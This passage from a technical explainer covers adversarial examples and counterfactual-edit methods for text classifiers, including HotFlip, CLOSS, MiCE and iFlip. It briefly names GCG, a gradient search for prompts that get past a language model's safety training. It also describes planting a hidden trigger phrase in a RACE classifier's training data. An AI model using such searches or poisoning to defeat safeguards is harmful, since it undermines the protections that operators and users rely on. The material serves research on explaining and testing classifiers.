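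A more recent explanation attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that an attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features whose overlaps add up to a large change in the feature under attack. In small models that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions, more overlap generally meant more vulnerability. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that 1,000 attacks on a model without this compression all failed.

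In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to connect the two explanations. In a small model with 30 robust and 70 non-robust features, training against attacks made the model drop all the non-robust features and no others. But Elimadi had defined the non-robust features as much weaker signals, which an attack can easily overwhelm, so the setup partly determined the result. Gorton and Lewis write that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted yet.

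If an adversarial edit to a text exploits a pattern in the training data, other classifiers trained on those data are likely to depend on the same pattern. An edit that exploits an accident or an overlap inside one network may reveal little beyond that network's behaviour on similar inputs. Running the edited text through several separately trained classifiers would help to distinguish the two cases. However, the experiments above used images or synthetic data, and predictive patterns in text can be easier to see. For example, anyone can understand the shortage of "cat" in SNLI's entailment examples once it has been pointed out.

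### Four possible outcomes of an edit

An edit can change the model's label, the true label, both or neither. The table sorts the toy review's edits by outcome and adds two more edits, which replace "wonderful" with "wooden" or "superb". Neither word is in the toy model's vocabulary, so both edits leave the total at +0.5.

| Model's label | True label | Toy edit | What it shows about the model's criterion |
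|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | 7/10 → 4/10, wonderful → weak | The model and the reader both separate these two texts, though perhaps on different grounds |
| Changes | Stays the same | 7/10 → seven/10 | The label depends on something that makes no difference to a reader (an adversarial example) |
| Stays the same | Changes | wonderful → wooden | Something that matters to a reader has too little effect on the label, or none (a missed change) |
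| Stays the same | Stays the same | wonderful → superb | This particular change is not enough to alter the label |

"Weak" and "wooden" are classified here by how a reader would probably judge them. Under IMDb's rule, "weak" would become an adversarial edit and "wooden" would no longer be a missed change, though the model's outputs would be the same.

Agreement between the model and the reader is weaker evidence than it looks. In the dog and cat example, the reader's label and the model's label both change to contradiction, but the model's may have changed because of a quirk in the dataset. A researcher would need further edits to find out, such as adding a cat to both the premise and the hypothesis so that the entailment still holds.

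A search for flips can never return a missed change, because it accepts only edits with f(x') ≠ f(x). If the program tries "wooden", the label stays positive and the program discards the edit. A user could see hundreds of valid edits without learning that the toy model gives a review with a "wooden" cast the same score as one with a "superb" cast. Attacks can't find missed changes either, because they also look for changes in the model's label.

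Finding missed changes requires starting from the true label, which a program can't easily do by itself. Gardner and colleagues note that automatic methods for moving a text across the true boundary usually depend on a model that can already do the task.

### Contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues had people make the edits instead, as in their test of BERT on film reviews. They call the altered versions of a test item its contrast set, and describe adversarial examples as "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets. The editors were researchers who knew the dataset well, and in most cases had created it. Gardner and colleagues recommend listing the linguistic phenomena that the dataset should test, then sampling test items and altering them accordingly. The editors did not consult a model while making their changes, so that its particular weaknesses would not influence their choices.

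They did this for ten datasets, producing up to about 1,000 altered items for each. Most items took one to three minutes to write. The edits are small for a human writer, but often larger than those a search program would make. In one IMDb example, the editor changed several phrases, so that the gags were "hilarious" instead of "copious" and the film created a deep connection with its audience instead of failing to.

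The main measure is consistency, the share of sets in which the model labels the original and all its altered versions correctly. The results below cover four of the datasets and use models that were at or near the best available in 2020.

| Dataset and task | Accuracy on original test | Accuracy on altered items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM: does an argument support a claim? | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
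| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| MATRES: which of two events came first? | 73.2% | 63.3% | 40.6% |
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |

The consistency scores aren't directly comparable across datasets, because a model has more chances to fail in a larger set. PERSPECTRUM has one altered item per set, while BoolQ has almost five.

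IMDb also has one altered review per original. There are only two labels, and the reviews in a pair have different true labels, so if BERT gets one right and the other wrong, it must have given both the same label. BERT was wrong on 6.2% of the original reviews and 15.8% of the altered ones, which add up to 22.0%. It got at least one review wrong in 22.2% of the pairs, so it can hardly ever have been wrong about both. In nearly all the failures, therefore, BERT kept the same label when the true label changed, and a search for flipped predictions would not have found them.

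When a model misses a change that should alter its answer, the error can reveal the criterion it uses. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". Gardner and colleagues tested a parser that scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark but was consistent on only 17.3% of such pairs. They concluded that it almost always decided from the words "demanded talks with" and ignored what came next.

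The researchers' own scores barely fell on the altered IMDb items and dropped by 1.2 points on PERSPECTRUM, which suggests that the altered items in those datasets were not much harder than the originals. On Quoref, which asks questions about who or what a passage refers to, their scores fell by 6.8 points, compared with 15.1 for the model, so greater difficulty may explain part of the model's decline there.

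Contrast sets can show that a model's boundary is wrong, but not that it is right, because nobody can label every text near the original. For example, the toy model would pass a contrast set that contained only the change from 7/10 to 4/10, but would fail one that also included an edit using "wooden".

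## Searching for edits with the model's own gradients

Experts write each edit in a contrast set by hand. A program can work much faster, but it can't try every possible replacement. If it has access to the classifier's weights, it can use gradients to narrow the choice, as attacks on image classifiers have long done.

### Why text resists gradient methods

A pixel's brightness is a number, so a program can use the gradient to raise or lower it slightly, whichever makes the target label more probable. It can then recompute the gradient and take another small step. The result is still an image after every step, and after enough steps the label usually changes.

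Tokens can't be changed in small steps, because no word lies a hundredth of the way from "wonderful" to "weak". A program can move a small step from the embedding of "wonderful", but the result is no longer the embedding of any token in the vocabulary. Rounding it to the nearest token will probably give "wonderful" again, and a step long enough to reach another token may be too long for the gradient to be accurate.

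*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) describes this return from continuous embeddings to discrete tokens as a major bottleneck for gradient-based attacks on text. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) adds that successful attacks therefore usually relied on heuristic rules for replacing words or characters. A program can still use gradients to rank real tokens as replacements, or to move the embeddings freely before a language model turns the result back into words.

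### HotFlip

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, took the ranking approach. They represent each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. Replacing token a with token b at position i moves the 1 from a's place to b's. Let J be the classifier's loss, which rises as the classifier gives less probability to the original label. The estimated effect of the replacement is

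ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂xᵢ(b) − ∂J/∂xᵢ(a)

Multiplying a one-hot vector by the table of embeddings gives the token's embedding, so the same estimate can be written as

ΔJ ≈ ∇J(eᵢ) · (e_b − e_a)

This is the gradient at position i multiplied by the difference between the two embeddings. Suppose embeddings had two numbers instead of 768, with "wonderful" at (1, 0), "weak" at (−1, 1) and "superb" at (1.2, 0.1), and the gradient at this position is (−0.3, 0.1). The estimate for replacing "wonderful" with "weak" is (−0.3 × −2) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.7. For "superb", it is (−0.3 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 0.1) = −0.05, so the search would try "weak" first.

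One run of the classifier and one gradient computation give these estimates for every replacement at every position. To make several changes, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partly edited texts, extends each by one more change, keeps the best results, and repeats. With a beam of ten texts and three changes, the search takes about 30 runs of the classifier and 30 gradient computations. Testing every replacement directly would take about nine million runs for a ten-token sentence.

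Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a news classifier that reads text character by character. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a report about the centenary of Soweto moved the label from World (57% probability) to Science and Technology (95%). The search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even counting only errors made with at least 0.9 confidence. Human readers' median accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on the altered articles, so nearly all of these edits were adversarial examples.

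Whole words were harder to attack. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" should change the label. To rule out such edits, they required the two words to have similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they did not replace very common words. Under these rules they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two changes, which is 2% of the sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. One replaced "good" with "terrific" in a sentence that calls "Enigma" a good name for such an obtuse film. These rules suit an attack, but they can exclude the edits that best show what "positive" means to the classifier, such as changing "good" to "bad".

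### The accuracy of the estimate

For the toy sentiment model, HotFlip's estimate would be exact, because that model only adds up weights. Replacing "wonderful" (+1.2) with "weak" (−1.0) lowers the total by 2.2 whatever other words are in the review. For a neural classifier, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) explains that the estimate assumes the loss is close to linear around the text and the other tokens stay the same. According to the paper, neither assumption holds in most cases, although the searches usually succeed anyway. Some attacks reduce the problem by using the gradient only to shortlist replacements, then running the classifier on each one.

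The same estimate guides newer attacks on large language models, including Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method for finding prompts that get past a model's safety training. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested the estimate on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They were looking for prompts that strongly activate particular features inside the model, rather than edits that change a label. They sampled replacements from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates and ran the model on each one. Tokens near the top of this list were hardly more likely to help than those near the bottom, but they produced a disproportionate share of the largest improvements. The estimate also tended to undervalue punctuation and formatting tokens that would have helped.

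Cardoso and colleagues also found that GCG, which makes some choices at random, could reach quite different results from the same starting prompt. If searches for label-changing edits behave similarly, they may miss tokens that affect the classifier's output, and the edit a user sees may depend partly on chance.

Nothing in HotFlip's objective favours readable text, and adding a fluency term doesn't always help. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested a descendant of GCG that has such a term. In one task, the program had to rewrite one sentence of a story about a politician's healthcare plan to make the model more likely to say that economists found the plan "rash" instead of "sound". It produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." This raises the probability of "rash" by bringing in the word's medical sense. The edit shows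 that the model's prediction responds to nearby medical vocabulary, but it shows very little about what would make a plan rash.

### CLOSS: from embeddings to candidate words

Pope and Fern wanted to understand how classifiers treat naturally occurring text, so they needed edits that were grammatical and plausible as well as valid. Their algorithm, CLOSS (Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-guided Search), moves the embeddings freely, uses a language model to turn them into candidate words, and then searches for a combination of these words that changes the label. The user sets Cmax, the largest share of tokens that an edit may change. It was 15% in the main experiments, which allows six changes in a review of 40 tokens.

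CLOSS begins with the embeddings of the original text, E = (e₀, …, eₙ₋₁), and looks for altered embeddings E' that minimise

CE(M(E'), y') + Σⱼ |e'ⱼ − eⱼ|

Here M is the classifier and y' is the target label. CE is cross-entropy, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives y'. It is about 3.9 when that probability is 0.02 and about 0.1 when it is 0.9. The second term adds up how far the embeddings have moved, and favours solutions that leave most of them unchanged. The loan formula of Wachter and colleagues has the same trade-off, with features such as income in place of embeddings. After this step, the classifier may well give the new label, but the altered embeddings don't correspond to any text.

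CLOSS gets words back with a language-model head, the layer that scores every token in the vocabulary at each position so that BERT can fill in blanks. Fine-tuning a classifier changes the layers beneath this head, so the original head no longer fits them. Pope and Fern therefore retrain the head on the texts they want to explain, which takes little time because there are only about 1,000 of them.

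The optimisation runs for K steps, and CLOSS passes the embeddings from each step through the classifier's layers and the retrained head. At every position, it then adds to a list of candidates the highest-scoring token that is neither the original nor already on the list. With the default K of 30, each position gets 30 candidates. Taking candidates from every step makes them more varied and less dependent on where the optimisation stops. For "wonderful", early steps might produce "great" and later ones "weak".

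CLOSS then discards most positions. It scores each one by its saliency, a measure of how much the token there affects the classifier's output ŷ:

saliency(i) = ‖∇ŷ(eᵢ) ⊙ eᵢ‖₂

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists number by number, and the double bars give the length of the resulting vector. CLOSS keeps as many positions as the edit is allowed to change. For the 40-token review, it keeps six positions, with 180 candidate substitutions in total.

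### Scoring substitutions in combination

In the toy model, the effects of two substitutions add up, but in a neural classifier they can depend on each other. For example, "a very good film" becomes negative if "not" replaces "very" or if "bad" replaces "good", but with both changes it becomes "a not bad film", which is mildly positive. A search that scored each substitution separately would rank the two together as the best edit.

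CLOSS deals with this by using Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games and measure how much each player contributes to the coalitions it might join. The players are the substitutions, and a coalition L is a set of substitutions at different positions. Its value, V(L), is how far the classifier's score moves towards the target label when CLOSS makes all the substitutions in L. To keep the calculation manageable, Pope and Fern consider only coalitions of one size, half the maximum number of changes. The value of a substitution s is then

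SV(s) = (average V of coalitions with s) − (average V of coalitions without s)

Take three substitutions, a, b and c, and coalitions of two, with V(ab) = 0.60, V(ac) = 0.10 and V(bc) = 0.20.

| Substitution | Average with it | Average without it | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0.60 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| b | (0.60 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| c | (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15 | 0.60 | −0.45 |

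The search would try b first, then a. The negative value for c means that c takes a place where another substitution would have moved the score further towards the target, even though both coalitions that include c move it in that direction. Because all coalitions have the same size, the values always add up to zero when the calculation covers every coalition, so they can rank substitutions but don't measure the separate effect of each one.

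The 40-token review has coalitions of three substitutions, and there are 540,000 of them. CLOSS tests a random sample. Each run of the classifier on a coalition of three provides evidence about three substitutions at once, so testing each of the 180 substitutions w times on average takes 180 × w / 3 runs. With the default w of 5, that is 300. The general formula is

runs = w × (Cmax × n × K) / (0.5 × Cmax × n) = 2wK = 2 × 5 × 30 = 300

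The text length, n, and Cmax both cancel out. A longer review has more candidate substitutions but also larger coalitions, so each run covers more substitutions. Pope and Fern found that raising w, the number of tests per substitution, above 5 made little difference to the failure rate.

### Building the edit

The last step is a beam search that starts from the unedited text. CLOSS extends each text in the beam with the substitutions with the best Shapley values (15 by default), skipping any that conflict with earlier changes. It runs the classifier on each result and ranks the results by the score for the target label minus the fraction of tokens changed. The best 15 form the next beam. CLOSS stops as soon as a text gets the target label and returns that text.

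The search favours small edits because it tests texts with one change before texts with two, but it doesn't guarantee the smallest edit. In the first round for the 40-token review, CLOSS tests only 15 of the 180 single substitutions, and their ranking reflects how well they work in groups of three. If a single substitution outside those 15 would have changed the label, CLOSS may return a longer edit.

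### Turning attacks into counterfactual methods

When Pope and Fern tested CLOSS in 2021, they found no counterfactual methods with open-source code to compare it with, so they adapted adversarial attacks. Most of these came from *TextAttack* (2020), a software framework that divides an attack into a goal, a set of constraints, a way of transforming the text and a search method. The constraints are meant to preserve the text's meaning and therefore its true label. Pope and Fern removed them because a counterfactual may change the true label.

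BAE, an attack by Garg and Ramakrishnan, masks a word and uses BERT to predict replacements. For "good" in "the food was good", BERT may predict "bad", which fits the sentence but reverses its meaning. BAE therefore uses a separate model to measure sentence similarity, and rejects replacements that make the sentence too different from the original. On IMDB reviews, BAE failed to change the label given by a classifier based on RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, 69.4% of the time. Without its constraints on replacements, it failed only 16.6% of the time.

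Other attacks improved less. The failure rate of TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, fell from 22.3% to 12.7% when Pope and Fern removed all its constraints except the one that keeps a replacement's embedding close to the original word's. Because of that remaining constraint, it still mostly proposed synonyms.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) instead tightened TextFooler's constraints, after finding that people often didn't think its edits preserved the meaning. One edit turned a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". Adding a grammar checker and requiring greater similarity cut TextFooler's success rate from over 80% to under 20%. Together, these experiments show that a flip rate depends heavily on which edits the search may consider, so an attack's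 failure to change a label is weak evidence that the label is stable.

Without the constraints, the adapted attacks can return either adversarial examples or edits that change the true label, as CLOSS can.

### Results from 2021

Pope and Fern used 1,000 IMDB reviews of up to 100 words, along with question-and-sentence pairs from QNLI. They reported the failure rate, which is one minus the flip rate. They also tuned HotFlip by widening its beam from 10 texts to 100 and requiring the new versions of each text to change different positions. The results below are for RoBERTa classifiers, and "unconstrained" means the attack was run without its constraints.

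| Method | IMDB: failures | IMDB: tokens changed | IMDB: perplexity | QNLI: failures | QNLI: tokens changed | QNLI: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSS | 4.2% | 3.1% | 72.4 | 5.1% | 3.3% | 92.4 |
| HotFlip, tuned | 7.1% | 5.1% | 122 | 3.4% | 4.0% | 125 |
| HotFlip, default | 37.0% | 6.5% | 145 | 18.8% | 4.7% | 130 |
| BERT-Attack, unconstrained | 6.3% | 4.4% | 78.2 | 6.7% | 4.0% | 87.1 |
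| BAE, unconstrained | 16.6% | 5.7% | 107 | 6.8% | 4.2% | 104 |

CLOSS had the fewest failures on IMDB, but tuned HotFlip had fewer on QNLI, where it also ran the classifier an average of 90 times per text, compared with 455 for CLOSS. Tuning changed HotFlip's failure rate by more than the difference that remained between the two methods. CLOSS had a clearer advantage in the quality of its edits, which changed fewer tokens and had much lower perplexity than HotFlip's.

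BERT-Attack uses no gradients, yet it came close to CLOSS on these classifiers and produced slightly more predictable text on QNLI. It did much worse against a BERT classifier on IMDB, where it failed 22.2% of the time, compared with 4.1% for CLOSS. The figures for tokens changed are averages over successful edits only, which makes methods with many failures look better if the texts they couldn't flip needed the most changes.

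Pope and Fern also asked eight people to rank edits by grammatical correctness. The test used 100 reviews of at most 50 tokens for which CLOSS, BERT-Attack and tuned HotFlip had all changed a BERT classifier's label. Two people ranked each set of three edits. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 1.54 for CLOSS, 1.68 for BERT-Attack and 2.50 for HotFlip. The difference between CLOSS and HotFlip was statistically significant. The ranking agrees with the perplexity scores, but Pope and Fern did not ask people whether the edits changed the true label or helped to explain the classifier.

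### What each part contributes

To see which parts of CLOSS were useful, Pope and Fern removed them one at a time. These results are also for RoBERTa.

| Version | IMDB: failures | IMDB: tokens changed | IMDB: perplexity | QNLI: failures | QNLI: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CLOSS | 4.2% | 3.1% | 72.4 | 5.1% | 92.4 |
| No Shapley values | 9.4% | 5.7% | 84.5 | 7.3% | 108 |
| No embedding optimisation | 7.3% | 3.3% | 63.3 | 7.2% | 72.2 |
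| Head not retrained | 5.5% | 3.2% | 73.7 | 7.9% | 94.7 |

Without Shapley values, CLOSS ranks substitutions by the saliency of their positions. Every measure then gets worse, and the edits become nearly twice as long on IMDB. A wider beam didn't make up for this, even when it used as many runs of the classifier. The search evidently needs information about which words work well together as well as which positions matter.

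Optimising the embeddings makes edits more likely to succeed but less natural. Without optimisation, failures on IMDB rise from 4.2% to 7.3%, while perplexity falls from 72.4 to 63.3. Optimisation moves the embeddings in directions that change the classifier's output, so the candidate words are more likely to influence the label. But it can also move the embeddings away from those that real text produces, which makes the head's suggestions less reliable. CLOSS sometimes produces non-words, as when it turned "I loved this mini series" into "I lovedoo mini series".

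Pope and Fern suggest skipping the optimisation when naturalness is important. McAleese and Keane used that version of CLOSS in their later comparison with prompted language models, where it had the highest flip rate. The choice affects what the edits can reveal about a classifier's criterion. With the optimisation, the classifier helps determine which words the search considers. Without it, a language model proposes words that suit the context and the classifier only determines which of them succeed, so the search may never try words that matter to the classifier but seem unlikely in context.

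The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the optimisation, because the version without it also replaces the fine-tuned layers and retrained head with the original language model. On QNLI, the version that optimised the embeddings but kept the original head failed slightly more often than the version with no optimisation (7.9% versus 7.2%). The optimisation may therefore depend on a head that fits the classifier.

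Most of the remaining failures came from limits on the search. On IMDB with RoBERTa, Pope and Fern reduced failures from 4.2% to 0.4% by raising K from 30 to 300, to 0.9% by widening the beam from 15 to 100, or to 2.1% by testing each substitution 50 times instead of 5. Nearly every review therefore had an edit that would change its label, so the existence of such an edit is uninformative. Any evidence about the classifier's criterion has to come from which words changed.

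A larger search takes more computation, since 300 candidates per position require 3,000 runs for the Shapley values alone. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes methods that train a generator in advance to minimise a similar loss, so they do not need a new search for each text. These generators give the user less control over which words change and may do worse on unusual texts.

### Limits of the approach

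CLOSS can only substitute one token for another, so it can't delete "not" from Ross and colleagues' question about pillow cases. Pope and Fern suspect that it sometimes turns sentiment phrases into non-words because it can't remove them. Results from BAE suggest that insertions can also matter a great deal. When Garg and Ramakrishnan attacked a BERT classifier of film-review sentences, 24.3% of the sentences could be flipped when BAE could both insert and replace words, but not when it could only replace them. BAE had to preserve the meaning of the sentences, so the share could differ for counterfactuals.

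CLOSS also works only for classifiers built on pretrained language models. It needs a head that can suggest a token for every position using the words on both sides, as masked models such as BERT have. Most chat models learn to predict the next token from the earlier ones, so the method would need changes to explain them.

HotFlip and CLOSS need the classifier's weights to compute gradients. Researchers have the weights of models they trained themselves and can download those of open models, but companies that offer a model only through an online service usually keep its weights private. Methods for these private models have to work from outputs alone. For example, iFlip by Wang and colleagues gives a language model the classifier's label and confidence and prompts it to revise the edit.

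## Letting a second language model write the edits

CLOSS uses a language model only to suggest single words. Other methods have a separate language model, called the editor, write the whole edit. The editor's text is usually easier to read, and some editors work without access to the classifier's weights. But an editor has its own associations with labels like "negative" and "science", and its edits may reflect those associations as well as the classifier's criterion.

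### MiCE

Ross and colleagues designed MiCE for classifiers whose gradients are available. Its editor is T5, a language model from Google that can fill gaps of any length. MiCE first trains the editor and then uses it to search for edits.

To train the editor, MiCE computes the gradient of the label's score with respect to each token's embedding in the classifier's training texts, which measures how strongly the score responds to that token. It blanks out the tokens with the largest gradients, between 20% and 55% of the text, and trains the editor to restore them from the label and the remaining words. For the toy review, the editor might receive "positive" followed by "A dull plot but a ___ cast. ___" and learn to fill in "wonderful" and "7/10". The labels can come from the dataset or, for users without labelled data, from the classifier.

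To explain a prediction, MiCE gives the editor the contrast class in place of the original label. The search then runs in rounds:

1. Blank out a share of the tokens, again choosing those with the largest gradients.
2. Have the editor fill the blanks in 15 different ways to suit the contrast class.
3. Run the classifier on all 15 versions. If one of them gets the contrast class, try a smaller share; if none does, try a larger one. Each round tests four shares between 0% and 55%, halving the remaining range each time.
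4. Return the smallest successful edit. If there is none, keep the three versions with the highest probability for the contrast class and start another round from them, up to a maximum of three rounds.

A round that starts from three texts produces 3 × 4 × 15 = 180 new versions. Ross and colleagues report that one edit takes about 15 seconds for an average IMDB review, which has around 230 tokens.

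They tested MiCE on RoBERTa classifiers for three tasks: IMDB reviews, newsgroup posts on six topics, and RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about short passages. The contrast class was always the classifier's second most probable class, usually the easiest to reach. In the table, edit size is the word-level edit distance divided by the length of the original text.

| Version | IMDB: flip rate | IMDB: edit size | Newsgroups: flip rate | Newsgroups: edit size | RACE: flip rate | RACE: edit size |
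|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MiCE | 100% | 17.3% | 99.2% | 26.1% | 91.5% | 33.1% |
| Random blanks in training | 100% | 25.7% | 96.8% | 37.8% | 79.9% | 44.0% |
| Editor not trained for the task | 99.5% | 36.0% | 94.1% | 41.8% | not tested | not tested |

Choosing the blanks at random during training made the edits a third to a half larger and lowered the flip rate on RACE by more than 11 percentage points. Training mainly made the edits smaller. Even an untrained T5 flipped nearly every IMDB review, because the search tries so many versions.

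The edits are still large compared with those of CLOSS, which changed only 3.1% of tokens when it explained a RoBERTa classifier of IMDB reviews. The two tests aren't directly comparable, since CLOSS worked on shorter reviews and could change at most 15% of the tokens. But a user who sees 40 changed words in a review will find it harder to tell which ones mattered.

### Editors that never see the classifier

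Polyjuice (2021) is a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on pairs of sentences and their counterfactuals. The user gives it a sentence and can add a control code such as "negation" or "delete" to choose the kind of change. Polyjuice is designed to produce varied rewrites and doesn't use a classifier, so a program has to run the classifier on its output and discard the rewrites that leave the label unchanged. The same rewrites can therefore be used with any number of classifiers.

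FIZLE, from 2024, uses no training and instead prompts a general-purpose language model. The simpler version prompts directly for a counterfactual. The guided version prompts the model first to identify the important words in the text, then to edit as few of them as possible. The model has no access to the classifier's internals, so its selection of important words is a guess.

McAleese and Keane compared both editors with gradient-based methods on BERT classifiers. They ran FIZLE with GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The difference was very large on QNLI, where the label indicates whether a sentence answers a question.

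| Method | Uses gradients | SST-2: flip rate | QNLI: flip rate | QNLI: similarity to original | QNLI: median perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSS | yes | 96% | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| HotFlip | yes | 63% | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| FIZLE, simple | no | 88% | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | no | 85% | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |
| Polyjuice | no | 35% | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |

On film reviews, most of GPT-4-Turbo's edits flipped BERT's label, evidently because what GPT-4-Turbo wrote as a negative review was close enough to what BERT classifies as one. On QNLI, its edits flipped fewer than half the labels, and it did worse when asked to pick out important words first. McAleese and Keane conclude that for some tasks a method can't reliably find the tokens that affect a classifier's prediction without the classifier's gradients. Polyjuice often returned only a question on QNLI, so the researchers had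 to add the answer sentence back.

The experiment doesn't separate two possible explanations for the low flip rates. GPT-4-Turbo may have failed to write a sentence that no longer answered the question, or it may have succeeded while BERT kept predicting that the sentence contained the answer. In the second case, the failed edit would be a missed change and would be evidence about BERT's criterion. Some of CLOSS's successes on QNLI may also be adversarial examples. Someone would have to judge the true labels of the edited pairs to find out.

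### Feeding the classifier's reactions back

A language model can use a classifier's outputs to revise its edits without access to the classifier's gradients. In iFlip, by Wang and colleagues, a prompted language model writes an edit and the program runs the classifier on it. If the classifier doesn't return the target label, the language model receives the failed edit with some feedback and tries again. The loop ends at the first success or after a fixed number of rounds.

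The feedback can be the classifier's confidence in its prediction, a list of the words that most influenced that prediction, or the editor's own written comments on the failed attempt. Wang and colleagues tested these kinds of feedback using three open models as editors, OLMo2-7B, Qwen3-32B and LLaMA3.3-70B. iFlip's flip rate was 78.8% higher in relative terms than that of three earlier methods that also prompt language models, and its edited texts were 4.95% less similar to the originals.

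The trade-off was worse than average on AG News, a set of news articles on four topics. With LLaMA3.3-70B as the editor, iFlip with all its feedback combined flipped 97.5% of the articles, compared with 41.6% for FIZLE, but semantic similarity was only 0.460, compared with 0.707 for FIZLE. Wang and colleagues observe that editors often rephrase whole sentences even when the feedback names specific words.

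They also removed or scrambled the feedback to see how much it contributed. The following flip rates are for OLMo2-7B. In the SNLI rows, the editor could change only the premise or only the hypothesis. "Influential words" are those that SHAP, an attribution method based on Shapley values, rated most important to the classifier.

| Data | FIZLE, one attempt | Repeated attempts, no feedback | Random words | Influential words | Confidence | Editor's comments |
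|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 58.5% | 96.4% | 97.0% | 96.8% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| AG News | 30.8% | 74.2% | 79.4% | 80.2% | 78.4% | 73.5% |
| SNLI, premise | 30.5% | 50.8% | 67.2% | 58.7% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| SNLI, hypothesis | 40.4% | 77.8% | 76.4% | 76.0% | 82.6% | 77.0% |

Most of the improvement over FIZLE comes from trying repeatedly and stopping at the first success, although iFlip's prompts also differ from FIZLE's. Giving the editor random words worked about as well as giving it influential ones, and clearly better when it changed SNLI premises. Averaged over the attribution methods, pointing the editor to the most important words instead of the least important ones did reduce the amount of editing by 11%, but it hardly changed the flip rate. So the classifier affects the result mainly by accepting or rejecting the editor's text.

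In a user study, three people rated edits of ten news articles on a six-point scale. For overall satisfaction, iFlip averaged 5.13 and FIZLE averaged 2.93. Some of FIZLE's edits did not change the label, which probably lowered its ratings. The participants did not try to predict the classifier's answers on other articles, so the ratings don't show whether they learned anything about the classifier from the edits.

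### Whose concept an edit shows

An editing model that is given the target label will write what it associates with that label. If it is asked to make the toy review negative, it might criticise the cast and lower the rating in the same edit. This edit would flip the prediction of a classifier that uses only ratings, and also that of one that uses only opinion words. A user would see the same explanation for both classifiers, although their criteria have nothing in common.

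The examples in Ross and colleagues' paper show how directly the label can shape the text. To change a newsgroup post from "talk" to "science", the editor replaced a "cult" expert with a "space" expert and a "raid" with a "discovery". In a RACE passage, the classifier had predicted that Ann would travel "by train", and the editor had to change the prediction to "on foot". The original says that the writer will meet Ann "at the train station", while the edited version says "at your home on foot". The editor put the required answer into the passage, which would likely change a reader's answer too.

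Ross and colleagues measured the effect of the label by withholding it from the editor during training, during the search, or both. They used the same IMDB classifier throughout.

| Label given in training | Label given in the search | Flip rate | Edit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 99.4% | 36.9% |
| No | Yes | 99.7% | 36.2% |
| Yes | No | 99.9% | 32.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 100% | 17.3% |

Teaching the editor what the labels mean halved the size of the edits. The classifier didn't change, so edit size must depend on how well the editor can predict which words will change the label, as well as on the classifier's boundary. A large edit may mean that the classifier's label is stable, or that the editor has learned the class incorrectly.

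The classifier still has some influence on what MiCE finds, because its gradients determine where the blanks go and its outputs determine which versions survive. To test whether this is enough to expose a fault, Ross and colleagues planted one by putting the phrase "It is interesting to note that" before the sentence containing the correct answer in 10% of a RACE classifier's training passages. The classifier's accuracy was 84%, the same as the ordinary classifier's, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem. In 17.2% of MiCE's edits for this classifier, the editor inserted the phrase, which a method that only scores the words already in a passage could not have found.

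This is good evidence that MiCE can reveal a classifier's quirk, but it leaves some doubt about whether the quirk came from the classifier or the editor. MiCE normally trains the editor on the same data as the classifier. If the editor was also trained on the doctored passages, it could have learned to associate the phrase with the target answer independently of the classifier. Running the same editor against the ordinary classifier would help to settle this. If the phrase appeared equally often, it would be coming from the editor.

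### Predictable words and randomised classifiers

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, found a related fault in input marginalisation, an attribution method that also relies on a language model for natural replacements. Attribution methods give each word a score for its influence on the label. The simplest one, leave-one-out, deletes the word and measures how far the label's probability falls. Because a sentence with a missing word can be ungrammatical, input marginalisation instead asks BERT for replacements and averages the classifier's output over them:

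f̄ᵢ = Σ_w p(w | the other words) × f(x with w at position i)

Here f is the probability the classifier gives to the label, and p is the probability BERT gives to the replacement w. The word's score is the difference between the log-odds of f(x) and those of f̄ᵢ, where the log-odds of a probability q are log₂(q / (1 − q)).

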